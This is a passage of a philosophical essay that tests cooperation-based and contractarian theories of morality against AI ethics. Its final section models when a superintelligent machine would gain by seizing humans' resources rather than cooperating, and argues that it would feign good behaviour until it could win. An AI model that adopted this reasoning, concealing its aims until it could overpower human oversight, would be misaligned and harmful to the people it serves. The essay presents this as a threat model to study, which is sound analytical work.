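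But the procedure made approval easier to find than condemnation. Under the instructions, the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough for a positive mark, whereas a negative mark required some sign of disapproval. Many of the words already imply a judgment, since ethnographers may call support for relatives loyalty when they admire it and favouritism when they are reporting a complaint. The codebook lists preferential treatment of one's family as an example of helping kin, and dividing spoils without favouritism as an example of fairness. If villagers condemned a headman for giving his brothers the best meat, a coder could record approval of fairness and overlook the disapproval of helping kin.

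The study defined respecting property to include not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that praised stealing cattle from its neighbours could still count as valuing property. The study recorded only whether a value was present in a society, not how far its members disagreed about it. If chiefs praised obedience and their slaves hated it, the study could still record respect as one of that society's values.

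Finally, a survey of seven cooperative behaviours cannot show that morality consists only of cooperation. Bloom said that people everywhere moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead. In another comment, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mentioned bans on killing cows in India and on selling kidneys, which they said prevent some people from getting what they need. Curry and colleagues suggested, as hypotheses for further research, that cooperation might explain some of these rules. Cows may serve as symbols of group identity, for example, and rules against adultery may protect an exchange between spouses. But if a theory can explain almost any rule by finding some cooperation behind it, it is hard to say what would count against it.

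### Cooperation that harms other people

The results bear directly on the first bridging premise, that cooperation is itself good. In an essay on the seven rules, ProSocial World (2018), a site devoted to evolutionary approaches to cooperation, says that "everyone agrees that cooperating, promoting the common good, is the right thing to do." Universal agreement would not make the claim true, for the reasons Hume and Moore gave. The essay also treats cooperating and promoting the common good as the same thing, though one often occurs without the other.

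Suppose twenty men from one camp steal cattle from herders outside their group. They plan the raid together, obey their leader, face danger and share the animals equally. Their conduct fits the descriptions of group loyalty, respect, bravery and fairness, and each man comes home richer than if he had gone alone. The payoffs in the hunters' game would be the same if the two valleys were two villages to attack, because the table has no entry for the villagers.

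Curry and colleagues accept something close to this as a prediction. When Bloom argued that hitting people is wrong everywhere, they replied that people judge harm by whether it serves cooperation. On their account, people condemn battery, approve of punishment and self-defence, and regard some of the harm done in conflicts between groups as morally neutral. Surveys they cite found that vengeance by a kin group was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in 38. Relatives who avenge a killing cooperate with one another, but they may target someone other than the killer.

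Slavery fits the property norm. When slave owners respect one another's claims, they avoid fighting over who controls whom, just as holders and newcomers avoid fighting in Hawk–Dove, where the contested resource can be a person as well as a field. Curry and colleagues noted that nearly every society in their sample recognised property, but that societies differed in who could own what. They list land, movable goods and "each other" as examples of what people owned.

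Whether a slave gains from submitting, and so whether slavery counts as cooperation, depends on what we compare it with. In the table above, giving way to a Hawk brings 0 and fighting it brings −3, so a slave who submits is better off than one who fights. Deference therefore counts as cooperation if the alternative is a fight, since both sides benefit, but not if the alternative is that the slave is left alone. The game takes the threat of violence as given, whether or not anyone had a right to make it.

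The theory's account of fairness has a similar difficulty. Curry and colleagues say one solution to bargaining problems is to divide a resource in proportion to the parties' bargaining power, which produces equal shares only when the parties are equally powerful. If a master can hold out much longer than a slave, the master gets much more. Few people would call this division fair, though it may well be stable.

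Honour killing harms a member of the killers' own group, as when a family kills a daughter who has eloped. Curry and colleagues suggest that where elders arrange marriages, people may condemn anyone who defies the elders, and that some consider it honourable to punish this defiance. The killing may preserve the family's alliances and deter the daughter's sisters from eloping. Her relatives could therefore gain from acting together, and the norm could help the family cooperate with other families.

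None of this refutes the theory as an explanation of moral beliefs. Explaining why raiders admire raiding would even be a success for the theory. But there is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to decide which norms to adopt, as Hutchins does for AI. If cooperation is good as such, then the raid, the slave owners' agreement and the killing are all good to the extent that they are cooperative.

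### Power and the spread of norms

The examples so far have treated norms as spreading because people who follow them do well, but a norm can also spread because someone powerful enforces it. *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms* (Cofnas, 2018) addresses a complaint that models of cultural evolution leave this out. In the standard models, people copy other people's beliefs and practices, favouring those of successful or prestigious people, but a ruler can impose a practice on people who would never have copied it.

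Cofnas illustrates the gap with an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Over 30 rounds, players could contribute money to a common fund. In each round they chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another and a group without sanctions. Most began in the group without sanctions, but free riders ruined it, and nearly everyone moved to the other group, where contributions rose close to the maximum. The cooperative norm appears to have spread because it produced better results.

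Cofnas points out that early humans had few opportunities to join another band, so they could rarely choose their rules by moving. Every player in the experiment's sanctioning group could punish every other, whereas in life the weak usually cannot punish the strong. The players also could not talk to one another. In two experiments by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, groups that could talk before playing soon agreed on a plan and on how to punish anyone who broke it. They earned about 95 per cent of the possible gains, even after paying for the punishments.

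Cofnas argues that people with power have sometimes used it to promote the common good. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he claims that from at least the early Middle Palaeolithic, majority coalitions controlled human bands and deliberately shaped moral norms to that end. If he is right, many cooperative norms began as rules that most people wanted and could enforce against bullies, which is a more attractive origin than blind copying. It is less reassuring for minorities within the band and for neighbouring bands, who had no say in what the majority enforced.

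His thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020), concludes more generally that which norms prevail in a society depends largely on the balance of power among its factions. People tend to enforce norms they believe serve their interests. This could also explain some of the approval that Curry and colleagues found. People may praise deference to chiefs because it settles disputes with little harm, or because chiefs reward those who praise it and punish those who don't. We can't tell which explanation is right from ethnographies that record the praise, and deference deserves less credit if the second is right.

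### The reply from wider cooperation

Defenders of the theory can answer that raiding and slavery are defective as cooperation. Curry and colleagues say that people condemn a form of cooperation only when it comes at the expense of a larger one. In their example, people condemn bank robbers' loyalty to one another because it undermines the cooperation on which everyone else depends. By the same reasoning, cattle raids are bad because they prevent the two camps from trading.

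Some evidence counts against this as a prediction about what people believe. Smith and Kurzban mention that people judge it impermissible to kill one person to save five, even though saving five seems to be the larger cooperative result. Curry and colleagues reply that evolved strategies work as fixed rules and don't calculate the best outcome in each case. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) also relates moral rigidity to cooperation, through a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. But if people follow fixed rules without comparing outcomes, they aren't comparing amounts of cooperation either. In the ethnographies, Curry and colleagues found 18 cases besides the Chuuk thieves in which two of the seven values conflicted, such as family and group. The texts presented both sides of these conflicts as good.

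If the reply is to serve as a standard for judging norms, it has to specify what "larger" means. Suppose a raid brings the raiders 10 and costs the herders 30, while trade would bring each camp 4. In total, the raid produces a loss of 20 and trade a gain of 8, so trade is better. But the raiders get 10 from the raid and only 4 from trade, so game theory predicts that they will raid if they can get away with it. To say that they ought to trade, one has to count the herders' losses as heavily as the raiders' gains. That is a moral judgement about whose interests matter, and though it may be an excellent one, it does not follow from the payoffs.

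Size alone would not be enough anyway. An empire that runs on slave labour may organise cooperation among millions of people, so if "larger" means involving more people, its cooperation is larger than that of a band of thirty equals. Most defenders would want to add that cooperation must not be exploitative, which the theory can better support because it already treats free riding as wrong. An owner who takes a slave's work without returning anything comparable looks like a free rider, and slavery would therefore violate reciprocity.

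However, slavery also satisfies the norms of property and deference, and the theory does not rank the seven values. Curry and colleagues expect societies to rank them differently according to the problems they face, and their impression from the ethnographies was that some societies put family above the group and others did the reverse. In his comment on the study, the philosopher David Wong doubted that any framework could justify a single correct answer to every serious conflict. He gave the example of a son whose father has stolen a sheep. Confucius said the son should not report him, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Someone who condemns slavery because reciprocity outweighs property is adding a ranking that the theory does not provide. Claiming that a slave's submission is not real cooperation also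 involves a choice, which is to compare submission with freedom rather than with a beating.

Curry's own standard, the common good, has the same problem because it depends on who is included. It permits slavery if it means the good of the slave owners' society as they define it. A standard that includes everyone affected rules slavery out, but that conclusion then depends on the moral decision to count everyone.

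A defender might still try to exclude exploitation without adding a moral judgement, by arguing that exploited people resist and make cooperation unstable. Cofnas agrees that norms which frustrate many people's evolved impulses are more likely to provoke resistance and so tend to be less stable. But slavery lasted for thousands of years in many parts of the world. This argument also gives owners a reason to treat slaves better only when the slaves can resist.

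## Gauthier's rational morality and Danielson's programmed players

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that agents who care only about their own goals still have reason to keep fair agreements, even when they would gain by breaking them. His argument bears on the second bridging premise, that following a norm serves the agent's own goals. In the earlier example, this premise implied that the purchasing program should keep the money, because the supplier was closing and nobody would find out. Gauthier's answer is that a program disposed to pay would do better overall, because suppliers would be more willing to deal with it.

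The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Gauthier as a Hobbesian contractarian, someone who derives morality from an agreement among self-interested people. John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon also base moral standards on an agreement, but unlike Gauthier, they assume that the people making it already want to justify those standards to one another.

### Two dispositions

David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain if each helped the other, but the one whose corn ripens first gains nothing by helping once his own harvest is in. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move one after the other, and notes that taking turns doesn't remove the problem. The prospect of future harvests might remove it, as in the repeated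 game, so suppose the first farmer is about to leave the district for good.

Thomas Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who accepts that agreements can be worth making but asks why anyone should keep an agreement when they would gain more by breaking it. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) answered by comparing two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever best serves its own goals. A constrained maximiser will give up some advantage to carry out a fair arrangement that benefits everyone in it, as long as it expects the others to do their part. It defects against partners it expects to defect.

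A constrained farmer would help with his neighbour's harvest even on his last day in the district, when he gains nothing by it. He has already gained, because his neighbour helped him the day before and would not have helped someone he expected to cheat. This works only if the neighbour can tell which kind of farmer he is dealing with. If nobody could read anyone else's disposition, a straightforward maximiser would pass as constrained, receive help and give none in return. If everyone could read dispositions perfectly, nobody would cooperate with a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier thought that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

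### When constraint pays

Suppose an agent gets 1 if it exploits its partner and 0 if its partner exploits it. Each agent gets *u*″ if both cooperate and *u*′ if both defect, where 0 < *u*′ < *u*″ < 1. Agents meet at random, and a share *r* of them are constrained. When two constrained agents meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. Otherwise both defect. When a constrained agent meets a straightforward one, the constrained agent mistakenly cooperates with probability *q* and gets 0. Otherwise both defect.

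Each kind of agent can count on *u*′ as a starting point. A constrained agent gains *u*″ − *u*′ when it cooperates successfully, which happens with probability *rp*, and loses *u*′ when a partner exploits it, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Its expected payoff is therefore

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

A straightforward agent gains 1 − *u*′ when it meets a constrained agent and deceives it, which happens with probability *rq*. Its expected payoff is

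*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

The constrained agent does better when its payoff is the larger of the two. Cancelling *u*′ and rearranging gives

*p*/*q* > [(1 − *r*)*u*′ + *r*(1 − *u*′)] / [*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

If *u*′ = 1/3, *u*″ = 2/3 and *r* = 1/2, the numerator is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 and the denominator is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so *p*/*q* must be greater than 3. Constrained agents must be more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to be exploited by a straightforward agent. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, a constrained agent has an expected utility of 0.45 and a straightforward one 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.4, the straightforward agent does better, with about 0.47 against 0.42.

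In an unpublished review of a book on Gauthier's theory, Elder (1993) considers the case where everyone else is constrained. Then *r* is 1, and the condition reduces to *p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′), where the right side is 2 with the payoffs above. Elder concludes that constraint serves an agent's interests when cooperating has nearly as high a payoff as cheating and is more likely to succeed. He considers this a modest result, since other values of the same quantities make cheating the better choice.

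The required ratio rises quickly as constrained agents become rarer. With these payoffs it equals 1 + 1/*r*, so it is 5 when a quarter of the population is constrained and 11 when a tenth is. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, constrained agents do better than straightforward maximisers only when more than about 29 per cent of the population is already constrained. A population of straightforward maximisers would therefore stay as it is, even though they would all do better if they all became constrained.

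This is a problem for the claim that rational agents would choose constraint. A newcomer to a settled population can treat *r* as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they choose. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, then similarly argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, not to a population of rational actors.

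### The terms of the agreement

A constrained maximiser keeps to an arrangement only if it is fair, so Gauthier also needs an account of fairness that assumes no prior moral commitment. He imagines rational bargainers who know who they are and what they can contribute. Each bargainer's relative concession is the fraction they give up of the most they could hope to gain from cooperating. Under Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, they choose the arrangement in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible.

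Suppose Ann could gain at most 80 from an agreement and Bob at most 40, and each unit Bob gets reduces Ann's gain by two. Gauthier's rule gives Ann 40 and Bob 20, so each concedes half of their maximum gain. Any other division would make one of them concede more than half, and Gauthier thinks that person would have no reason to accept it.

These gains depend on where the bargaining starts. If Ann begins by robbing Bob and then offers to stop, Bob gains from paying her to stop. Gauthier rules this out with the Lockean proviso, which forbids an agent to make others worse off except to avoid becoming worse off itself. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that the baseline is what the other person could expect in the agent's absence. Ann therefore may not make Bob worse off than he would have been without her, but she doesn't have to make him better off.

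Curry's theory doesn't specify whether a slave's submission should be compared with being beaten or with being free. Gauthier's proviso compares it with the slave's life without the owner, so the owner cannot count refraining from beating the slave as a contribution to the bargain. But Gauthier then has to explain why a purely self-interested owner would accept the proviso.

### Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

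The philosopher Peter Danielson accepted Gauthier's aim and tested the idea with computer programs. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he entered programs he called moral robots in tournaments against amoral competitors, and the robots did better in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. He used single encounters because, as Elder explains, both he and Gauthier thought that a player who cooperates for the sake of later rounds is not restraining its self-interest. Instead of repeating the games, Danielson made each player a program that could read the other programs and work out what they would do.

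Gauthier's constrained maximiser corresponds to a conditional cooperator, a program that cooperates with any partner that will cooperate with it. Danielson noticed that this program gains nothing by cooperating with partners that cooperate whatever it does. He therefore wrote a reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with partners that would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected, and so exploits unconditional cooperators. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, compares the conditional cooperator to a merchant who always sells at a fair price, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who does so only if the customer bargains.

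A small calculation shows why the reciprocal cooperator wins. Multiplying the payoffs in the worked example by three gives 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and 0 for being exploited. The calculation assumes that programs read one another perfectly and that each meets one program of every type, including its own.

| Payoff to | Against unconditional cooperator | Against defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
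|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The reciprocal cooperator does better than Gauthier's player only because it exploits the unconditional cooperator. The two do equally well against every other player, so they tie if no unconditional cooperators exist.

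Gauthier replied that Danielson had created a "moral monster". Danielson answered by considering the whole population. According to Philipps, he argued that conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, and so indirectly help the defectors who exploit them, whereas reciprocal cooperators drive out both unconditional cooperators and defectors. Suppose half of a population cooperates unconditionally, a tenth defects, and the remaining 40 per cent are conditional cooperators. With the payoffs in the table, defectors average 2 and conditional cooperators 1.9, so defection spreads. If the 40 per cent are reciprocal cooperators instead, they average 2.4 while defectors still average 2.

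But the policy that produces this improvement also lowers the unconditional cooperators' average from 1.8 to 1.0 and the whole population's average from 1.86 to 1.66. Philipps compares the policy to a farmer killing all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Applied to people, he says, it would mean expelling asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis had nobody to attack. He concludes that this attempt to derive morality from rationality fails once we imagine real people in the roles.

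Danielson's result therefore seriously weakens the claim that the rational agent is the moral one. Gauthier defended constraint by arguing that constrained agents do better among others who can detect their dispositions. By that test, an agent should keep agreements with partners who can retaliate and cheat those who would never retaliate. Most people would regard cheating someone because she is trusting as worse than ordinary cheating. Gauthier could say that the proviso forbids it, since the victim would have been better off without the exploiter. But the moral objection would then depend on the proviso, which the reciprocal cooperator would still have no self-interested reason to accept.

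Reciprocal cooperation may not always be the more rational policy. Philipps points out that bargaining takes time, and cites Max Weber's observation that American department stores prospered by offering everyone the same low price without haggling. He also notes that when two reciprocal cooperators meet, each will cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own, so neither can safely go first, and the rule alone does not determine what they do. Their cooperation in the table therefore depends on an extra rule. Philipps suggests that players with the same rule should cooperate when that rule does not settle what to do, and notes that Danielson had proposed something similar.

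Other players might also refuse to deal with a program that exploits the trusting. Suppose we add a boycotter, which acts like a conditional cooperator except that it defects against reciprocal cooperators. A reciprocal cooperator then gains 1 more than a conditional cooperator whenever it meets an unconditional one, and 1 less whenever it meets a boycotter. It does better only if unconditional cooperators outnumber boycotters. The boycotter also gives up a profitable partner each time it boycotts, so conditional cooperators can free ride on its efforts. Philipps shows how quickly the number of possible responses grows. A player can respond to what its partner does in 4 ways, to its partner's rule for responding in 16, and to rules of the next kind in 65,536. He suspects that rationality and morality coincide only temporarily, because a more elaborate rule can always separate them again.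 In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) returned to the question of which reciprocal strategies survive when they compete with one another.

The connection is weaker still in Hawk–Dove games, also called Chicken. Philipps gives the example of two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike. The dike will hold if either farmer reinforces it before a storm, but each would rather leave the work to the other. A threat works better than a promise here, because a farmer who convincingly refuses to help leaves his neighbour to choose between doing all the work and losing his fields. It pays to give way to tough players and to be tough with those who give way, a policy that would be foolish in the prisoner's dilemma.

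### Binmore on commitment and fairness

The economist Ken Binmore rejects an assumption that Gauthier's whole comparison depends on, that a rational agent can choose a disposition and be bound by it later. Once the farmer's corn is in, he can reconsider what would serve his goals. If he is fully rational he will leave, whatever he resolved the day before. His neighbour, who is also rational, knows this, so even a perfect reading of the farmer's present intention would give no reason to expect him to keep it. On this view, rational players cannot cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium.

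One reply is that people do bind themselves. The political philosopher Gaus argues that there is impressive evidence that people follow moral rules they have internalised even when they lose a lot by it. He describes experiments in which one player could take some of a partner's money and the partner could retaliate. After being punished, only the players who thought their own taking had been unfair took less in the next round. So a farmer who would feel ashamed to leave his neighbour's corn unharvested may well keep his word.

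However, this evidence supports a claim about human psychology, not about rationality. If shame changes what the farmer wants, returning the help may serve his goals, and he is no longer an example of a purely self-interested agent keeping an agreement against his interests. Gaus also notes that models of how people internalise norms often produce a mixed population of rule-followers and opportunists.

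Binmore's objection has less force against programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that conditional strategies make more sense as designs for agents than as intentions that an agent forms during a game. A program written to return help will do so, because it has no step at which it reconsiders. A real machine's ability to commit itself this way depends on whether it can rewrite its own code and whether its partners can check that the code they inspect is the code it runs. Even when programs can read each other's code, two that each try to predict the other before moving can get stuck in an endless loop.

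Binmore's own theory doesn't rely on commitment. He models social life as a repeated game in which many arrangements are equilibria. Suppose two farmers will be neighbours for life and could settle into any of three arrangements, worth 6 and 2, 4 and 4, or 2 and 6 to them respectively. Each arrangement is self-enforcing because a farmer who cheated would lose the other's help. The farmers therefore have reason to keep to whichever arrangement they choose, but they still need a way to agree on one, since they would lose a great deal by quarrelling over it. Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved to solve this problem, much as a convention about which side of the road to drive on solves a simpler one.

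Binmore thinks these norms work roughly as Rawls's thought experiment does, in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. He thinks the practice probably began with sharing food. A hunter who didn't know whether he would be lucky tomorrow had reason to support a rule that helped the unlucky. If two cautious people had to choose without knowing which farmer they would be, they would take 4 and 4.

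This account avoids Gauthier's difficulty, because nobody has to act against their interests. But the parties can use fairness norms only to choose among arrangements that they already have reason to keep. If one farmer could seize the other's land without risk, 4 and 4 would not be an equilibrium, and the farmers could not use the norm to select it. Binmore also offers his theory as an explanation of why people care about fairness, so it does not by itself show that they ought to.

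### Keeping an agreement that nobody made

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is willing to grant that constrained maximisation might sometimes be rational. He is more troubled that Gauthier's agents must keep an agreement they never made. They follow the terms they would have accepted in an imaginary negotiation, and Carlsmith asks why those terms should bind a self-interested agent.

He illustrates the problem with an eccentric who offers you ten million dollars to press a button. For the next four hours, the button will make you disposed to tear out some of your hair whenever you hear a certain word. It makes sense to press it, but once you have the money, it is much less clear that tearing out your hair is rational. If you never received the offer, you plainly have no reason to do it, even though you would have agreed to it in some imaginable situation. Since people would agree to almost anything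 in some situation, Gauthier has to explain why his imaginary negotiation matters when other imaginary situations don't.

Gauthier answered in 2013 that following such terms brings society as close as possible to being a voluntary association. Carlsmith finds this attractive but beside the point, because a purely self-interested agent need not care whether society is voluntary. He objects to the proviso on similar grounds. A weak person might benefit from refusing every offer that builds on earlier violence, but a strong person can equally resolve to refuse the weak person anything better. Gauthier's theory of rationality does not clearly favour the weak person's resolution.

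Carlsmith also thinks the theory gives the wrong kind of reason for acting well. On Gauthier's account, an egoist who beats up a homeless man for fun and gets away with it has made a complicated mistake about his own advantage, like someone who saves too little for retirement. The homeless man's suffering matters on this account only because he would have demanded protection from such attacks as part of a bargain. Most people would say that the suffering itself makes the attack wrong.

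Carlsmith once considered this objection nearly decisive but now finds it less convincing. If reasons depend on what an agent cares about, the usual alternative to Gauthier's view is that an egoist who doesn't care about the man has no reason to spare him, and Gauthier at least tries to find one. Gauthier also expected people who cooperate successfully to become fond of one another and stop calculating, as friends do. That may be true of humans, but it depends on their psychology and need not hold for a machine.

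### People with nothing to offer

The most serious objection is that an agreement for mutual advantage leaves out anyone whose cooperation is worth nothing to the others. Carlsmith imagines two men, Big and Little. Each can produce one happy day for himself or two for the other, so both would gain by helping each other. But Big can also produce three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, three days are better than the two he would get by cooperating, and Gauthier's theory gives him no reason to refrain. On Carlsmith's reading, the proviso does not protect Little either, because it binds agents only towards those they intend to cooperate with.

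Little at least has something to offer. Animals, people not yet born, and some severely disabled people have nothing to give in return, or no way to give it. They are outside every bargain, so the theory permits others to treat them in whatever way those others find useful. The theory also leaves people who are bad at detecting lies unprotected. A constrained agent earns cooperation by being recognisable as constrained, so someone who can deceive a particular group perfectly has no need to be constrained towards its members, who would lose their protection because they were easier to fool.

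Gauthier saw this consequence and accepted it. In *Morals by Agreement* he says that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. The elderly do not, because they earned their care through earlier work. He replies to critics that we may condemn the mistreatment of those outside, and that many people will protect them out of affection or sympathy, but that such condemnation cannot appeal to a morality that binds every rational agent regardless of its feelings. He challenges anyone who thinks reason alone requires more to show where the requirement comes from.

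This position is consistent, and it may be all that can be derived from self-interest. But it falls well short of the morality Gauthier set out to defend, which he described as an impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interests. Under his agreement, a disabled child with loving parents is safe because her parents have something to offer and will insist on her protection, while an orphan with the same disability has no claim on anyone.

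The strongest may have no use for an agreement even with people who can contribute. In *Cooperation Un-Veiled*, Alexander imagines a hundred men ranked by strength, each able to oppress everyone below him without risk. The strongest has no reason to sign a ban on oppression. The second strongest then has no reason to sign either, because the only man who could oppress him has not signed. The same reasoning applies down the ranks, so nobody who could oppress anyone will sign.

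## Waser's claim that ethics is the rational choice, and the reply from unequal power

The strongest man in Alexander's example refuses to sign a ban on oppression because nobody can oppress him. The AI researcher Mark Waser would call him short-sighted. In papers and posts from 2008 to 2014, Waser argued that any agent with enough foresight will choose to behave ethically, whatever its goals. If he is right, machines should become safer as they become more intelligent.

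### Waser's argument

In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, Waser (2008) argued that ethical behaviour is an attractor for agents that have goals. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move into from nearby states, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. He summarised the argument in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2008) and claimed there that humans are basically moral and do wrong only because they lack foresight and intelligence.

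He explained his reasoning in *Waser’s 3 Goals of Morality*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The post begins with three rules in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. An agent should not be selfish, it "should not be short-sighted or over-optimize", and it should "maximize the progress towards and fulfillment of all conscious and willed goals". In applying the third rule, it should give equal weight to its own goals and those of others, and to the number of goals fulfilled and their diversity.

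Waser then argues that an agent that thought clearly would accept such rules for the sake of its own goals:

1. Every agent wants to achieve its own goals.
2. Agents live in a community whose members can help or hinder them.
3. The community makes most progress towards everyone's goals when its members behave ethically and improve the community.
4. A rational community therefore punishes members who do not, if only by refusing to help them.
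5. Therefore each member achieves its own goals best by behaving ethically and improving the community.

Step 3 cannot support the conclusion without step 4, because what is best for a group may not be best for each member, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Punishment can align the two if it is likely and severe enough, but each member may leave the punishing to others, as conditional cooperators do when they free ride on boycotters.

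Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion is weaker than Waser's third rule. An agent that wants help and fears interference has reason to do whatever the agents around it reward. That may mean keeping promises, but among cattle raiders it means joining the raid. The argument gives an agent no reason to count a stranger's goals equally with its own if the stranger can neither help nor hinder it.

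The third rule is also hard to apply. Suppose one policy would fulfil a hundred goals that are nearly all alike, and another would fulfil sixty goals of many different kinds. Giving number and diversity equal importance doesn't settle which policy is better, because we have no common unit for measuring them.

Waser's readers objected mostly to his wording. One could not see what "don't over-optimize" could mean other than failing to improve things that ought to be improved. Waser answered that people pursue money at the expense of their happiness, and that simulations often run normally until a missing detail makes them produce absurd values. A reader replied that someone who sacrifices happiness for money is optimising the wrong thing. A machine that followed Waser's advice would not start pursuing happiness; it would waste some of its money to avoid having too much. Another reader suggested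 telling the agent to optimise its top-level goal. Waser called this clear and helpful, but on that reading the second rule adds nothing to the third.

The rule against selfishness raises a harder problem. One reader pointed out that humans have self-centred goals by default and balance them against the good of others, whereas a machine may have no such goals. Is a machine selfish if it makes its creator happy in ways that harm everyone else, or makes humanity happy in ways that harm other animals?

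Waser also argues from human nature that agents need a community. He cites the primatologist Frans de Waal, who describes humans as "obligatorily gregarious", meaning that they must live in groups to survive. A machine that controlled its own power supply and factories might not need a group. Waser proposes extending the definition of intelligence to include the desire to live and work together in an inclusive community, and says that intelligence of this kind would threaten nobody. But a brilliant planner without that desire would be just as dangerous if we stopped calling it intelligent. The definition works better as a goal for designers, and Waser also uses it that way, urging them to build companions rather than slaves.

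### A society with an overclass

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines would probably pursue resources as human sociopaths do unless their designers gave them goals that prevented this. Waser offered humans as a counterexample. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) wrote that an agent that ignores everyone else's interests can get away with it only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

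Goertzel (2008), in *Ethics as an Attractor*, raised the problem of unequal power within a week of the symposium where Waser presented his first paper. An oppressed human underclass may revolt successfully because its members have roughly the same natural abilities as their oppressors. Goertzel imagined a society in which a more capable group takes control, then kills or promotes any able member of the underclass and kills or demotes any incapable member of its own class. After some generations, he suggested, people would behave ethically within each class, but the overclass would exploit the underclass. Nothing like this has happened among humans, but AI systems need not have similar abilities.

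Goertzel therefore accepted a narrower claim, that ethics may be an attractor among agents of roughly equal ability. Even this claim means only that a society that almost has ethics will come to have it. A society that starts out differently may settle into some other pattern.

Hibbard (2005) had made a related point in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*. He described ethics as a social contract that has gradually moved towards equality, and warned that intelligent machines could reverse this by ending the roughly equal distribution of intelligence. He proposed regulating the machines' motives, which designers can choose, unlike the competitive motives that humans inherited.

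Waser replied to Goertzel that slavery ended because it was less profitable in the long run than cooperation, not because slaves revolted. Goertzel answered that slaves had never been much less capable than their owners. Relative capability affects profit as well as the chance of revolt. An owner may gain by freeing a worker and paying wages if a free worker produces more. But if a machine could use the land and energy that keep a person alive to produce more than that person could ever offer in trade, it would lose by freeing the person.

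### When seizing pays better than cooperating

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined three ways intelligence might make a machine benevolent. The machine might treat people well because doing so serves its goals, it might acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that none of these is enough, or likely, unless designers deliberately bring it about.

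Waser's argument relies on the machine treating people well because doing so serves its goals. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Fox said that this kind of benevolence depends on other agents being able to monitor, punish and reward. Humans may not be able to do this to a superintelligence.

A calculation shows how the incentive changes. Suppose a machine gets 60 by cooperating with humans. If it tries to seize what they have, it gets 100 if it succeeds and −50 if it fails. With a chance *p* of success, an attempt is worth

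100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50.

This is less than 60 as long as *p* is below 110/150, or about 73 per cent. Up to that point, Waser is right that a machine with any goals should cooperate. But the humans' losses affect the calculation only to the extent that their resistance makes failure more likely or worse for the machine.

For simplicity, we now assume that the machine's chance of success equals its share of the two sides' combined power, and that its power relative to humans doubles every year.

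| Year | Machine's power relative to humans | Chance of success | Value of attempting seizure | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 | 60 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 70 | 60 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 83 | 60 |

Seizure becomes the better choice when the ratio passes 2.75 to 1, after about a year and a half. Harsher punishment would delay this. If the penalty for failure were 500 instead of 50, the machine would need a 93 per cent chance of success, which it would reach at a ratio of 14 to 1, after nearly four years. Raising the value of cooperation from 60 to 90 would have the same effect. But punishment matters less as failure becomes unlikely. If the machine's success becomes certain, cooperation remains the better choice only if it is worth at least 100, the value of everything the machine could take.

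A machine that expected its power to grow would also have a reason to behave well until it could win. Waser expects foresight to make a machine ethical, but in this case it would only lead the machine to wait, and people could infer little from its good behaviour in the first year about how it would behave in the third.

### Machines that change their own goals

People who foresee this might refuse to let the machine grow. It would then benefit from showing them, while it is still weak, that it will never turn on them. A lasting benevolent disposition would let it do so, much as Gauthier's farmer gets help by being the kind of person who returns it. A machine might be able to give itself such a disposition by editing its own goals.

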